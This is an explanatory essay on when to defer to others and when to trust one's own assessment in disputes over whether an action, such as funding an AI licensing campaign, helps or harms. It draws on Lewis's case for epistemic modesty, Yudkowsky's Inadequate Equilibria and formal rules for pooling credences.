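# Deference and independent judgment when people disagree about whether an action helps or harms

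## What it means for an action's sign to be contested

People who try to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often share a goal but disagree about what serves it. Two people who have read the same papers and fear the same catastrophe may disagree about whether a new law would make it more or less likely. Each must then decide whether to defer to the other, which means adopting the other's view or giving it much more weight than their own, or to trust their own assessment and act on it.

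Philosophers treat this problem as part of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and economists have studied what happens when many people copy one another. Two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists, have argued about it with their own careers and money at stake. Effective altruists look for the ways of doing the most good, and the rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, want to reason more accurately.

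The sign of an action is positive if its expected effect on the goal is good, and negative if that effect is bad. An action backfires when it is meant to help but makes the outcome worse than it would have been otherwise. For example, a campaign to make the world safer backfires if the world becomes safer afterward but would have become even safer without it.

### Probably helping and helping in expectation

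An action's expected effect is the sum of the sizes of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 15 units of harm, it will probably help, but its expected effect is (0.55 × 10) − (0.45 × 15) = 5.5 − 6.75 = −1.25, so its sign is negative.

More generally, if an action does an amount of good *b* with probability *p*, and otherwise does an amount of harm *h*, its sign is positive only when *p* is greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*). If *b* is 10 and *h* is 15, *p* must be greater than 60%. An action that will probably do harm can still have a positive sign. For example, a 40% chance of 20 units of good and a 60% chance of 5 units of harm give an expected value of +5.

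People often conflate the two ideas, usually through the phrase "net positive". For instance, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives a tentative guess of perhaps 60% for the chance that work on AI safety has done more good than harm so far. Whether that is good news depends on how large the harm would be in the other 40% of cases. With the sizes in the example above, a 60% chance is exactly break-even.

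Possible harm also matters when the sign stays positive. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers grants up to 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) compares two hypothetical $1 million grants. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. The second has the same chance of success, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Although it is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, its expected value is only 20 units. The possible harm doubles the cost per expected unit of benefit from $25,000 to $50,000, and a funder who requires a minimum return per dollar may refuse the grant for that reason alone.

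The foundation calls the underlying problem "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether reaching some intermediate goal would be good or bad in the long run. Its staff had encountered this more often in AI governance than in some of their other areas, such as technical research grants.

### A foundation officer and five colleagues

For example, a foundation officer might have to decide whether to fund a public campaign for AI licensing, meaning laws that forbid companies to build or release the most capable AI systems without a government permit. She thinks the campaign would help. She asks five colleagues who are as well informed as she is. One agrees, and the other four think it would backfire.

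The officer is invented, but Open Philanthropy has asked the same question, whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. The four colleagues could also raise other worries, most of which appear in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*. The law could be bad. Activism could turn people against the cause or make AI a partisan issue. Permits could concentrate power in a few companies and the government that licenses them, and some policies could make conflict between great powers more likely.

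People can disagree about whether an action helps or harms without being ignorant or wanting different things. *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on backfire in AI safety, includes an example from the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Many policies that make humans less likely to lose control of AI also make a small group of humans more likely to end up with too much power. Whether to favor such a policy depends on the relative size of the two risks, and Wiblin observes that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

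Suppose, with made-up numbers, that everyone at the foundation agrees licensing would remove a tenth of the risk of losing control and add one percentage point to the risk of an equally terrible concentration of power. Someone who puts the initial risk of losing control at 50% expects licensing to remove five points of risk and add one, so they fund the campaign. Someone who puts it at 0.1% is appalled, because licensing would add the same one point while removing only a hundredth of a point. They agree on every mechanism and every effect of the law. The sign flips at an initial risk of 10%, which falls within the range Wiblin describes.

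How seriously the officer should take her colleagues depends first on whether they are her epistemic peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) treats a peer, in the sense that matters here, as someone about as likely as you to answer the question correctly. Peers can differ in what makes them reliable, as long as their advantages cancel out. One colleague may know more about legislation, while another may have spent longer on the question or have fewer biases about it.

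Under this definition, I might rate an acquaintance as exactly as likely as I am to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and still be 95% sure that if she denies it, she is wrong, because I rated her expecting that she would agree with me. Two students with a long shared record of math homework are in a different position. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%, so neither has grounds to favor their own answer over the other's. The encyclopedia's term for people in this stronger relation is conditional peers.

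The officer and her colleagues had agreed about most things before this grant, and they have no record of past disagreements to consult.

### Why the dispute lasts

A tally is also unlikely to build up soon. The campaign might take years to produce a law, and the law might take years more to affect how companies build AI. By then much else will have changed, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the foundation had kept its money.

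Open Philanthropy introduced its grants with a success story about nuclear weapons. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the arsenal of the collapsing Soviet Union. The task force's report helped persuade the US Senate to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons, and by 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The funders' share of the credit is debatable, but inspectors can count warheads, and few people in the debate wanted more of them loose. No similar count can show whether a licensing law helped, because even with a perfect record of permits granted and refused, the four colleagues could still say that the dangerous work had moved abroad.

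A project's popularity or funding can make it harder to see whether the project helps or harms. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that do no good, or do harm, without the people running them noticing. The paper splits impact into adoption multiplied by effectiveness. It is fairly easy to observe adoption, which is whether anyone uses or supports a project, but no market signal reveals effectiveness, which is whether the project reduces the risk. A company that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, while a safety project can keep its users, citations and funding even if it addresses the wrong problem or offers a solution that does not work.

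Under this multiplication, if effectiveness falls below zero, every additional supporter adds to the damage. The officer's campaign could gather a million signatures and pass its bill, and these results would fit her view and that of the four equally well. Brinkman and colleagues don't estimate how common hidden failure is, and it is hard to see how they could, since counting failures requires detecting them.

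AI also differs from causes where people at least agree on the goal. In the 2025 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds that work to make AI safer helps at barely better than even. He contrasted AI with global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever you are trying to do.

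Waiting for the dispute to end is also a choice with consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a doctor who cannot tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. She can suspend judgment, but while she investigates for days, the patient is not having surgery. The officer can likewise suspend judgment about whether the campaign would help or backfire, but she will still either sign the grant or not.

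### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

An impression is what a person would believe from their own look at the evidence, before counting other people's opinions. An all-things-considered belief is what they believe after counting those opinions too. The officer's impression might be that the campaign has a 70% chance of helping. After counting the opinions of four well-informed people who disagree, her all-things-considered belief might be 45%. She can hold and report both without contradiction.

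Her impression can still reflect her colleagues' arguments. If one of them explains how a licensing law could entrench the largest companies, and she finds this convincing, her impression should change. The impression leaves out the mere fact that the colleague believes it.

In *Naming beliefs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Finney (2008) took up a complaint by a commenter, Rolf Nelson, that there was no good term for the beliefs people would hold if they weren't swayed by everyone else's disagreement. Finney thought these beliefs are arguably the more helpful ones to know, even for people who go along with the majority. According to the wiki entry *Independent impression* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the name "independent impression" in reply. A year later, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk urged LessWrong readers to distinguish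 explicitly between impressions and beliefs. Few people used the idea again until 2017, when Katja Grace revived it and others arrived at it separately.

The effective altruist writer Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", a credence being a degree of belief between 0 and 1. He needed the distinction because people who average opinions can count some of them more than once. Adam's credence in some claim is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. After hearing Adam's, Beatrice moves to the midpoint and announces 0.6. Charlie examines the evidence himself and arrives at 0.4. If he averages his own figure with the two he has heard, he gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6, but the average of the three people's original credences is about 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, and he can't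 know this because Beatrice announced only her updated credence.

Lewis concluded that it is usually more useful to state your impression in public and keep your all-things-considered belief mostly for private use. This is awkward for the officer, who would have to tell a meeting that the campaign looks good to her and then vote against it. But if all six people at the foundation state only their final beliefs, a seventh cannot tell whether four people made separate assessments or one made an assessment and the other three trusted it.

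The line is not always sharp. Robin Hanson, the economist who ran Overcoming Bias, objected in 2009 that there are many degrees of indirection between the two. If I recently looked something up in an encyclopedia, and you vaguely remember looking it up long ago, it is unclear which of us has an impression. Almost everything the officer knows about licensing came from other people at some point, but she can still keep track of whether she has examined the case for a claim or has only heard who believes it.

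### Deferring to knowledge and deferring to a role

So far deference has meant epistemic deference, giving more weight to someone's view because they are in a better position to know. People also defer because a job, a law or an agreement requires it. If the foundation's director tells the officer that the board has decided against funding political campaigns, the officer should probably turn the campaign down or resign. But she has no reason to change her mind about whether the campaign would help, since the board may never have considered that question.

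Large projects depend on this second sort of deference. Six people cannot run a foundation together if each insists on acting on their own view of every grant. Such deference also leaves people's beliefs alone, provided everyone knows what is going on. The officer can tell the director that she will follow the policy but still thinks the campaign looks good. The director may then explain something the officer had missed, or may reconsider.

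Problems start when people lose track of whether they are deferring in what they do or in what they believe. A director often does know more than an officer, so an officer who follows an instruction can easily come to believe whatever would justify it. Over time, an operating assumption becomes something that everyone at the foundation "knows". Organizations encourage this when they press staff to agree but only need them to cooperate, and a visitor who counts how many people hold the view will mistake their agreement for evidence.

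Epistemic deference can go wrong even when the officer picks the right expert. The expert may have only ten minutes for her and know nothing about the campaign's budget, its organizers or the politicians they hope to win over. Worse, she may never speak to the expert, and defer instead to what she imagines the expert would say, based on an article about something else. If she always defers, she also gets fewer chances to test her judgment against results and improve it.

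### Two ways to go wrong

The officer could drop the campaign because four colleagues object, even though three of them are repeating the fourth. This is the danger of herding. Its purest form is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their own evidence stops reaching the group. Colleagues who trained in the same place and read the same few writers can also make a correlated error, a mistake they share because their judgments have a common source, even if they never discuss the grant.

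Or she could fund it because she finds her own argument decisive, when the four have already heard it and know what is wrong with it. Lewis considers this the more common failing. His impression, which is not based on a count, is that even people known for being right against the consensus are wrong more often than not when they challenge it.

Guarding against either danger tends to expose her to the other, and she cannot learn which one she is facing from advice to be humble or to think for herself. People who have thought hard about cases like hers disagree on several questions. One is how many independent assessments of the evidence support the four objections. Another is whether she has any reason to trust her judgment over her colleagues', apart from the fact that they disagree with her. A third is whether it should count against acting that her signature alone would launch the campaign.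 This matters because of the unilateralist's curse: when well-meaning people can each act alone, they take a harmful action more often than their typical judgment would warrant. The last is whether anyone at the foundation, on either side, knows enough about the campaign's total effects to say if its sign is positive or negative.

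## The case for following the expert consensus

Lewis would tell the officer to count her own opinion of the campaign as one of six, and to give more weight to anyone who knows more about the subject. This is a strong form of epistemic modesty, the policy of giving your own impression no more weight than a peer's. Almost everyone accepts a weaker form. If you think the garbage goes out on Thursday but see every neighbor's bins on the street on Tuesday, you should at least wonder whether you have the right day. Lewis goes much further and argues that, in nearly all cases, your all-things-considered belief should be whatever an idealized consensus of experts would believe, however persuasive you find the case against it.

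Lewis opens with the example of a mother who plans to bet that Google's share price will fall. Her child could argue with her about what Google is worth, or could point out that she would be betting against hedge funds with better data, that few day traders make much money, and that the whole family thinks the bet is a bad idea. The last three points are about how well people in her position tend to judge such things, rather than about Google itself. Lewis thinks considerations of this kind should settle almost everything we believe.

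### Two people and a tree

Lewis's main argument uses Adam and Beatrice, whose credences were 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose the claim is that a certain tree is an oak. They are equally good at identifying trees, and they have discussed this one until each knows everything the other has noticed. Adam still finds the shape of the leaves convincing, but Beatrice doesn't.

Oliver has not seen the tree. He knows only Adam's and Beatrice's credences and that the two are peers. He has no reason to lean toward either of them, so he should settle on 0.6. Lewis says that if the same disagreement arose over 10,000 trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always siding with one person. But Adam also knows everything Oliver knows, including that he and Beatrice are equally likely to be the one who is missing something. The right credence can't depend on which of the two people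 he is, so he and Beatrice should both move to 0.6 as well.

Lewis argues that averaging doesn't throw away Adam's evidence, though Adam might object that he has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Adam's 0.8 already summarizes everything he noticed about the tree, and the average includes that 0.8. If he moves to 0.6 and then edges back up because the leaves look like oak leaves, he counts the leaves twice.

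With more people, the argument becomes statistical. A poor thermometer gives a better result if you average several readings, because some of the errors cancel out. If each judge's typical error is σ, and the errors are independent and scatter around the truth, the typical error of the average of *n* judges is σ/√*n*. Ten judges cut the error to about a third, and a hundred to a tenth. If the six people at the foundation were each typically off by 20 percentage points, their average would be off by about 8. Both conditions matter a great deal, because if all six lean 15 points too low for the same reason, averaging will not remove those 15 points.

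The opinion of someone who knows more than you do should count for more than a peer's, and sometimes for nearly everything. Lewis compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, checking the sundial adds practically nothing. So his rule of thumb is to find the people most plausibly expert on the question and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

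### "How are you better?"

Many people accept all this and still think they have found an exception. A student in an introductory economics class learns that a minimum wage can put low-skilled workers out of a job, and concludes that the policy is a mistake. Lewis points to a poll of 38 American economists who split fairly evenly on whether a minimum wage would reduce such employment, and who leaned in favor of the policy overall. These economists all learned the student's argument in their own introductory classes, and it is much more likely that they know something the student doesn't than that they have forgotten it.

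Others try to discredit the experts. The officer might say that her four opponents all trained at the same few institutions and picked up a distrust of politics there. Lewis's test for this move is the question "How are you better?" If she trained at those institutions too, the criticism also applies to her. If she says that her colleagues have a poor record of predicting what laws will do, she needs a better record, and she may not have one at all. Even if only they are biased, they may know enough more than she does to make up for it. Lewis observes that drug companies have every incentive to exaggerate but still find it easier to produce favorable evidence for a drug that works. If she does discredit all four, other knowledgeable people, such as legal scholars outside the foundation, may also think she is wrong.

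She may have evidence that her colleagues lack, such as what legislators have told her they would put in the bill. Lewis advises showing it to her colleagues and seeing how much they change their views. If they barely do, she has probably overrated it. Until she can show them, she should believe what she expects they would believe after seeing it, allowing for her fondness for her own discovery. Lewis also passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion to settle such cases with a bet. A dissenter and a skeptic hire an expert to read the dissenter's argument, and the skeptic pays the fee if the expert changes their mind. Otherwise, the dissenter pays.

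The test requires dissenters to show that they are better than the experts, but it does not require the experts to be any good. Lewis accepts this. If a field is so divided or biased that even its best people show no sign of approaching the truth, he sees little reason to expect an outsider to do better, so the modest response is to have no confident view. The officer could therefore fail the test completely even if her colleagues' objections were worth little.

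### Letting someone else decide

So far, deferring has meant moving a credence toward someone else's. The simplest precise definition is that you defer to an expert if you would adopt their opinions as your own once you learned them. This definition fails for experts who doubt themselves. Suppose a lawyer is 70% sure that she is the best-informed person on AI licensing. If you assume that she is, you must be 100% sure of it, so you can't also adopt her 70% credence.

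Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that you defer to someone if, whatever choice you faced, you would rather make it with their probabilities than with your own, while keeping your own values. The officer could defer to the lawyer in this sense even if the two cared about different things, because she would take only the lawyer's probabilities and still decide for herself how bad each outcome would be.

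They prove that you defer to someone in this sense exactly when you expect their estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure. The result depends on counting a broad range of measures as reasonable, and it covers estimates of quantities as well as the probabilities of yes-or-no claims. Deference can also be limited to one subject. You might let a weather forecaster make every decision that depends on tomorrow's rain, but not ask them whether to throw out old fruit.

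Philosophers disagree about how an expert's opinion should affect the reasons you already had. Linda Zagzebski holds that once you recognize someone as an authority, their belief replaces your own reasons. Jennifer Lackey and others hold that the authority's belief is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with everything else you know.

The best argument for replacement is based on track records. Suppose an adviser is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and the officer is right about 60%, with independent errors. They will disagree 44% of the time, and the adviser will be right in 73% of those cases. If she overrules him whenever her own reasons favor the other answer, she will usually make things worse. But if he tells her that a bill passed yesterday and she knows the legislature was closed, she should not ignore what she knows. Someone who favors replacement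 can answer that he is no longer an authority on that question, but she can only notice this by using the reasons his advice was supposed to replace.

One of Dorst and colleagues' examples shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a consultant will tell the officer that a bill is certain to pass, has a 60% chance of passing, or is certain to fail. The officer thinks the probabilities of these answers are a quarter, a half and a quarter. She trusts him when he is certain, but thinks that when he says 60%, the bill passes half the time. Someone then offers her a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if the bill passes.

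If she relies only on her own 50% estimate, she declines the ticket and gains nothing. If she lets the consultant decide, he buys it whenever his estimate is 60% or higher, and her expected gain is 8.75 cents. If she combines his answer with what she knows about him, she buys only when he is certain, and her expected gain is 11.25 cents. Deferring to him is therefore better than relying on herself, and using both judgments is better still. This favors the view that an expert's opinion is evidence to add to one's own, provided she really does know when he is overconfident. If she is mistaken about that, it is safer to replace her judgment with his.

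### Where plain averaging fails

Lewis admits in a footnote that splitting the difference exactly "doesn't quite work", but says that some more precise rule will give much the same results. In the neatest counterexample, which he credits to Finney, two coins both land heads, and you see one while I see the other. Each of us reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Our reports average 50%, but once we hear them we can both be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero.

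Averaging can never produce a credence more extreme than those that go into it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think this is a serious fault when people have different evidence. Suppose you and I both start at 50% on whether the campaign would help. You read about past licensing laws and move to 60%. I interview legislators and also move to 60%. If our evidence is independent, together it supports more than 60%, because each of us has found a reason that the other lacked. Their rule multiplies the two credences and rescales the result:

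(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. They offer the rule as a heuristic for people who can't do the full calculation, which would require an opinion in advance about what every peer might say. They do not assume that peers share their evidence, whereas Lewis's peers, Adam and Beatrice, have seen all the same evidence and disagree about what it shows. Multiplying Adam's and Beatrice's credences would therefore count the same evidence twice.

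Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show when multiplying people's probabilities is exactly right. Suppose two people want to know how biased a coin is, and each tosses it 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging their opinions about the bias gives a curve with two humps, one at a low chance of heads and one at a high chance. Multiplying them gives a single peak in the middle, which is what all 40 tosses support. For this to work, their evidence must be independent once the coin's bias is fixed, and they must agree on how probable that evidence would be for each possible bias. They must also have started with no preference between hypotheses, or correct for their starting point.

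The correction can be large. If two people both start at 10% and independent evidence moves each of them to 20%, the combined evidence supports 36%. Multiplying their odds without the correction gives 6%, which is below the 10% they started with, even though both found evidence in favor.

Multiplying is also wrong when the question is about a single chance event. Suppose each person tosses the coin 20 times and gets 15 heads. Each is then about 73% confident that the next toss will be heads. Multiplying would raise this to 88%, but 30 heads in 40 tosses supports only about 74%, because the second person's tosses don't make the coin more biased. Here Pettigrew and Weisberg's formula is a slightly adjusted average.

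The officer therefore has to ask what her colleagues' numbers mean. Suppose her impression is that the campaign has a 70% chance of helping, her one supporter says 60% and the four objectors say 35% each. The plain average is 45%. If all six started at 50% and have independent evidence about some settled fact, such as whether a particular loophole would defeat the law, multiplying their odds together gives 23%. If the four objectors are all relying on the same piece of evidence, it should count once, and the answer is 65%. If they all say 35% because they agree that everything depends on who wins the next election, their figure reflects the uncertainty of the election, and she shouldn't treat their agreement as four separate reasons for pessimism. On Lewis's principles she should take her colleagues seriously in all these cases, but she has to learn how they reached their opinions to know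 how much to adjust her own.

### Whether modesty defeats itself

Lewis tells people to follow the experts. The experts on how to respond to disagreement are epistemologists, and by his own reading only a minority of them hold views like his, so it seems that following his own advice would lead him to give up his view.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, illustrates the problem with two invented philosophers. Connie is 99% confident that people should move toward a peer who disagrees with them, and Steadman is equally confident that they should hold firm. Neither can persuade the other. Connie regards Steadman as a peer, so she follows her own view and drops to about 50%. But she now gives even odds to Steadman's view, on which she should have stayed at 99%. If she splits the difference between what the two views recommend, she goes back up to about 75%. She then has reason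 to give compromising more weight, which brings her down to about 62%, and so on.

The philosopher Matt Weiner showed that in a slightly simplified case the process settles at two-thirds. Even so, Connie's reasoning is bizarre, because the more likely she thinks it is that people should hold firm, the more confident she becomes that they shouldn't.

Adam Elga, another philosopher, raised a more basic problem in 2010. A method for forming beliefs contradicts itself if following it ever requires switching to a rival method. Suppose that, under modesty, the officer should be 45% confident in the campaign. She should also lose confidence in modesty, since so many epistemologists reject it. But if she then takes her colleagues less seriously, she will drift back toward 70%, which violates modesty. Elga's solution was to be modest about everything except modesty itself. He argued that this exception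 isn't arbitrary, because the view is inconsistent without it.

Lewis reluctantly reaches the same conclusion. If modesty defeats itself, he writes, "so much the worse for modesty". He offers what he calls incomplete defenses. His opponents seem to him to be arguing that people are entitled to hold firm, not that they are more accurate when they do. He concedes, though, that a modest person should also be modest about whether accuracy is all that matters. He adds that other theories, including milder versions of modesty, have similar trouble when applied to themselves. He grants that a good solution to the problem might rule out his strong version of modesty and leave a weaker one.

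Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, doubts that the exemption fits the reasons for being modest. People form views about modesty by the same kind of thinking that leads them to errors in the rest of philosophy. Anyone who stays fully confident in modesty has to explain how they got this question right when so many specialists got it wrong.

Christensen would let modesty apply to itself. A person who does this may conclude that her modest beliefs are probably irrational, and keep them anyway. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and many of them think it can never be rational. Christensen had previously defended it on grounds of accuracy. In his example, a student named Modini is 95% confident of her answer to a famous puzzle in decision theory, and drops to 75% when she learns how the specialists divide. Some older students then convince her that rational people rely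 on their own minds and ignore evidence that they might be mistaken. By that standard her 75% is irrational, but she keeps it because she expects it to be more accurate than 95% and cares more about accuracy than about being rational.

Christensen now rejects this as a general defense. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the accuracy of a credence, so a modest person can be talked out of the measure that the defense needs. Suppose the older students also persuade a classmate, who is also at 75%, that inaccuracy is the distance between a credence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. He expects his own credence to be off by (0.75 × 0.25) + (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.375, and a credence of 95% to be off by only (0.75 × 0.05) + (0.25 × 0.95) = 0.275. By this measure his modest belief looks less accurate than the stubborn one, so he can't justify it in Modini's way.

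Christensen keeps both modesty and the claim that akrasia can be rational, and he thinks they never needed the defense. If you learn that you did a calculation while short of oxygen, you should lose confidence in the result, because people short of oxygen often get calculations wrong. But learning that your belief fails the older students' test gives you no evidence about whether it is true, just as learning that a die is red gives you no reason to change your odds on rolling a two.

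If this is right, the officer can doubt the theory of modesty and still reasonably listen to her colleagues, because she has evidence that she makes mistakes whether or not philosophers agree on how to respond to it. But the principle Christensen defends is looser than Lewis's. It requires people's confidence to reflect the evidence of their own fallibility but doesn't specify exactly how, so it doesn't establish that the officer's opinion deserves one vote in six.

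### From facts to signs

Most of Lewis's examples involve a fact that someone could check, such as the species of a tree or the number of candies in a jar. It is harder to check whether the licensing campaign does more good than harm, and some of his arguments apply to that question better than others.

The lack of feedback weakens the symmetry argument least. That argument requires only that the officer have no more reason to trust herself than her colleagues, and without feedback none of the six has a track record. The averaging argument is weakened more. We know that guesses about the number of candies in a jar tend to scatter around the true number because people have opened the jars and counted. Nobody has done this for judgments about whether AI policies backfire, so nobody knows whether the errors cancel out. The comparison with the atomic clock is weaker still, since it depends on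 someone having tested the clock.

It is also unclear who the experts are. Lewis discusses a person in the early 1940s who wants to know whether vastly more powerful explosives are coming. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, you have to know that the question is really about physics. For AI licensing, the candidates include lawyers, engineers, economists and people who run political campaigns, each of whom knows about a different part of the problem.

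For such cases, Lewis suggests working out for yourself how the considerations fit together and deferring to others on how much each one weighs. The officer could ask campaigners how likely the bill is to pass and economists how many companies would move abroad, but she would still have to combine the answers. Lewis says that people usually agree about which way a single consideration points, and that the hard part is weighing it against the others. He says he struggles when there are many considerations on both sides. Questions about whether an action helps or harms are usually of this kind.

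Deferring on every factual question doesn't guarantee agreement on the sign. An abstract example from Dorst and colleagues can be applied to the campaign. Suppose it could do 29 units of good, 3 units of harm or 13 units of harm, and the officer gives these outcomes probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. Her expected effect is −0.26, so she would refuse the grant. She also has an adviser whom she trusts about every yes-or-no claim. For example, if she learned that he was at least 60% confident of something, she would become at least 60% confident too. She has narrowed his probabilities down to three possibilities, and in each case his expected effect would be at least 0.3. She therefore trusts him about every claim but disagrees with him about whether to fund the campaign. To defer to him on the sign, she would also have to trust his estimates of quantities, including the size of the total effect.

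The method of averaging can determine whether an action is judged to help or harm. In the earlier licensing example, the law helps if the initial risk of losing control of AI is above 10% and harms if it is below. Suppose one person puts the risk at 50% and a peer puts it at 0.1%. The plain average is about 25%, so the law helps. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, the square root of the two odds multiplied together. This gives a probability of about 3%, so the law harms. The choice hardly matters for Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4, where the two methods give 0.60 and 0.62. Lewis's promise that a better rule would give much the same results is plausible for trees, but it can fail when people disagree as widely as they do about AI.

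Lewis thinks that modesty should govern actions as well as beliefs. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for unorthodox views in his research but says that anyone in his position who became dictator should carry out the policy that most economists favor. The officer has similar power on a much smaller scale, since she can sign the grant herself. But four objections out of six opinions are a weak consensus, and an average probability of 45% that the campaign will help is not in itself a reason to refuse. At that probability, the expected effect is still positive if the possible good is more than about 1.2 times as large as the possible harm. If all six agreed that the good was twice as large, she could be as modest as Lewis asks and still fund the campaign against the advice of most of her colleagues.

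## The case for trusting one's own assessment

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that how far you should trust a group depends on details that a general rule of modesty ignores, such as what its members gain or lose by being right or wrong. The mother who wanted to bet against Google would have been trading against hedge funds that get rich by finding mistakes like hers. The officer disagrees with four colleagues who will lose nothing if they are wrong.

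### Why a whole field can be wrong

Yudkowsky wouldn't bet against the market price of Google shares. Hedge funds pay physicists large sums to price shares, and they soon find out who was right. A trader who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it without persuading anyone else, and her purchase helps to correct the price. In an old joke, an economist won't pick up a $20 bill because someone would have taken it already. That reasoning is silly on a quiet street, but it makes more sense if the bill has been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours.

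His main example of the opposite case is the Bank of Japan. From reading Scott Sumner and other economists, he had come to believe that the bank was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. When a friend asked how he could know, he answered that the bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and that nobody else could set the policy. An investor who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected it. The governors might still have been right, but their expertise alone was not a strong reason to think so. A decent argument from economists with a record of good predictions was therefore enough to convince him, even though he had no theory of what had gone wrong inside the bank.

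Under a new governor, the bank then set out to double the money supply, and Yudkowsky reports that the economy grew by 2.3%. This is weak evidence, since economies speed up and slow down for many reasons. One reader of *Inadequate Equilibria* doubted that the old policy had been so bad. Between 1992 and 2007, Japanese output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States, and unemployment never rose above 5.6%. Another reader objected that a modest person could have reached the same conclusion by trusting the economists with the better record. A harder test would be a case in which an amateur rejected the bank's judgment using only their own argument.

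AI strategy is more like central banking than share trading, because nobody makes a fortune by showing that a licensing campaign would backfire, and a funder who is wrong about it may never find out. But the same is true of the officer, so if bad incentives are a reason for her to trust her colleagues less, they are also a reason to trust herself less.

### Telling when a field is failing

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that modesty stops people from noticing when experts fail. If the officer's rule is to defer to experts, whatever she observes, she will do the same thing whether they are excellent or useless. If she says she has checked and found them useless, a modest friend will reply that every crackpot says the same.

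He compares this to dreaming. Suppose that people are dreaming a third of the time when they believe they are awake. If the only evidence you may use is that you think you are awake, you should be just 67% sure that you are. You are much surer than that because you have other evidence, and that evidence still counts even though dreamers don't notice that they lack it. In the same way, he thinks, someone who has studied common errors of reasoning and practiced avoiding them may take this into account when judging their own reliability.

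The comparison helps the officer only if she has evidence that mistaken people usually lack. A written record of her past predictions might be such evidence, but her feeling that her argument is decisive is not, because people with bad arguments feel the same way. Yudkowsky is probably right that no advice can stop a determined crackpot from misusing it, but the officer still has to find out whether she is one.

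His own method is to judge case by case and check the results. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, he recalls rushing his girlfriend to an emergency room because he feared brain damage, when she was actually having a migraine. He also describes a dermatologist who treated his dandruff as eczema, without success. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered a stronger antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and got rid of it. He concluded that he should check what doctors tell him, and that he shouldn't trust himself either.

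He also learned which people to defer to. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find some volunteers and improvise. The script failed, and he became much more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He was the better-known teacher of such skills at the time, so deferring to reputation would have favored his plan over hers.

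Yudkowsky estimates in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a person might substantially improve on what their civilization knows between zero and two times in their life, after years of work each time. Perhaps once a year, they might combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them personally. Much more often, they can pick a side in a dispute between experts. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometer race, which is far easier than winning it.

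He also warns against assuming that everything is broken. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted, partly because they had already ruled out 90% of the range where it could be. They found it in the remaining 10%. The book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, rejects both modesty and immodesty as rules of thumb, because people who use either to correct a real bias tend to overcorrect.

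Lewis replies that this approach works only if a fairly large number of fields are bad enough for a careful outsider to do better, and the outsider can reliably tell which ones they are. Otherwise, modesty is the better policy.

Some made-up numbers show why both matter. Suppose one field in ten is failing, and the officer recognizes 80% of the failing fields but also judges 20% of the sound ones to be failing. Out of 100 fields, she will judge 26 to be failing and be right about only 8 of them, or 31%. If four fields in ten were failing, the figure would be 73%. Even then, she would know only that the experts were unreliable, and would still have to find the right answer herself.

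*Book review* (2017), a response to Yudkowsky on the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that if the average voter could easily see how to fix a failing political institution, someone would probably have fixed it. People who claim to see a solution should therefore have decent evidence that they are better than average at finding one. Yudkowsky could point to a script that failed within months and a shampoo that worked, but the officer has no comparable evidence about licensing.

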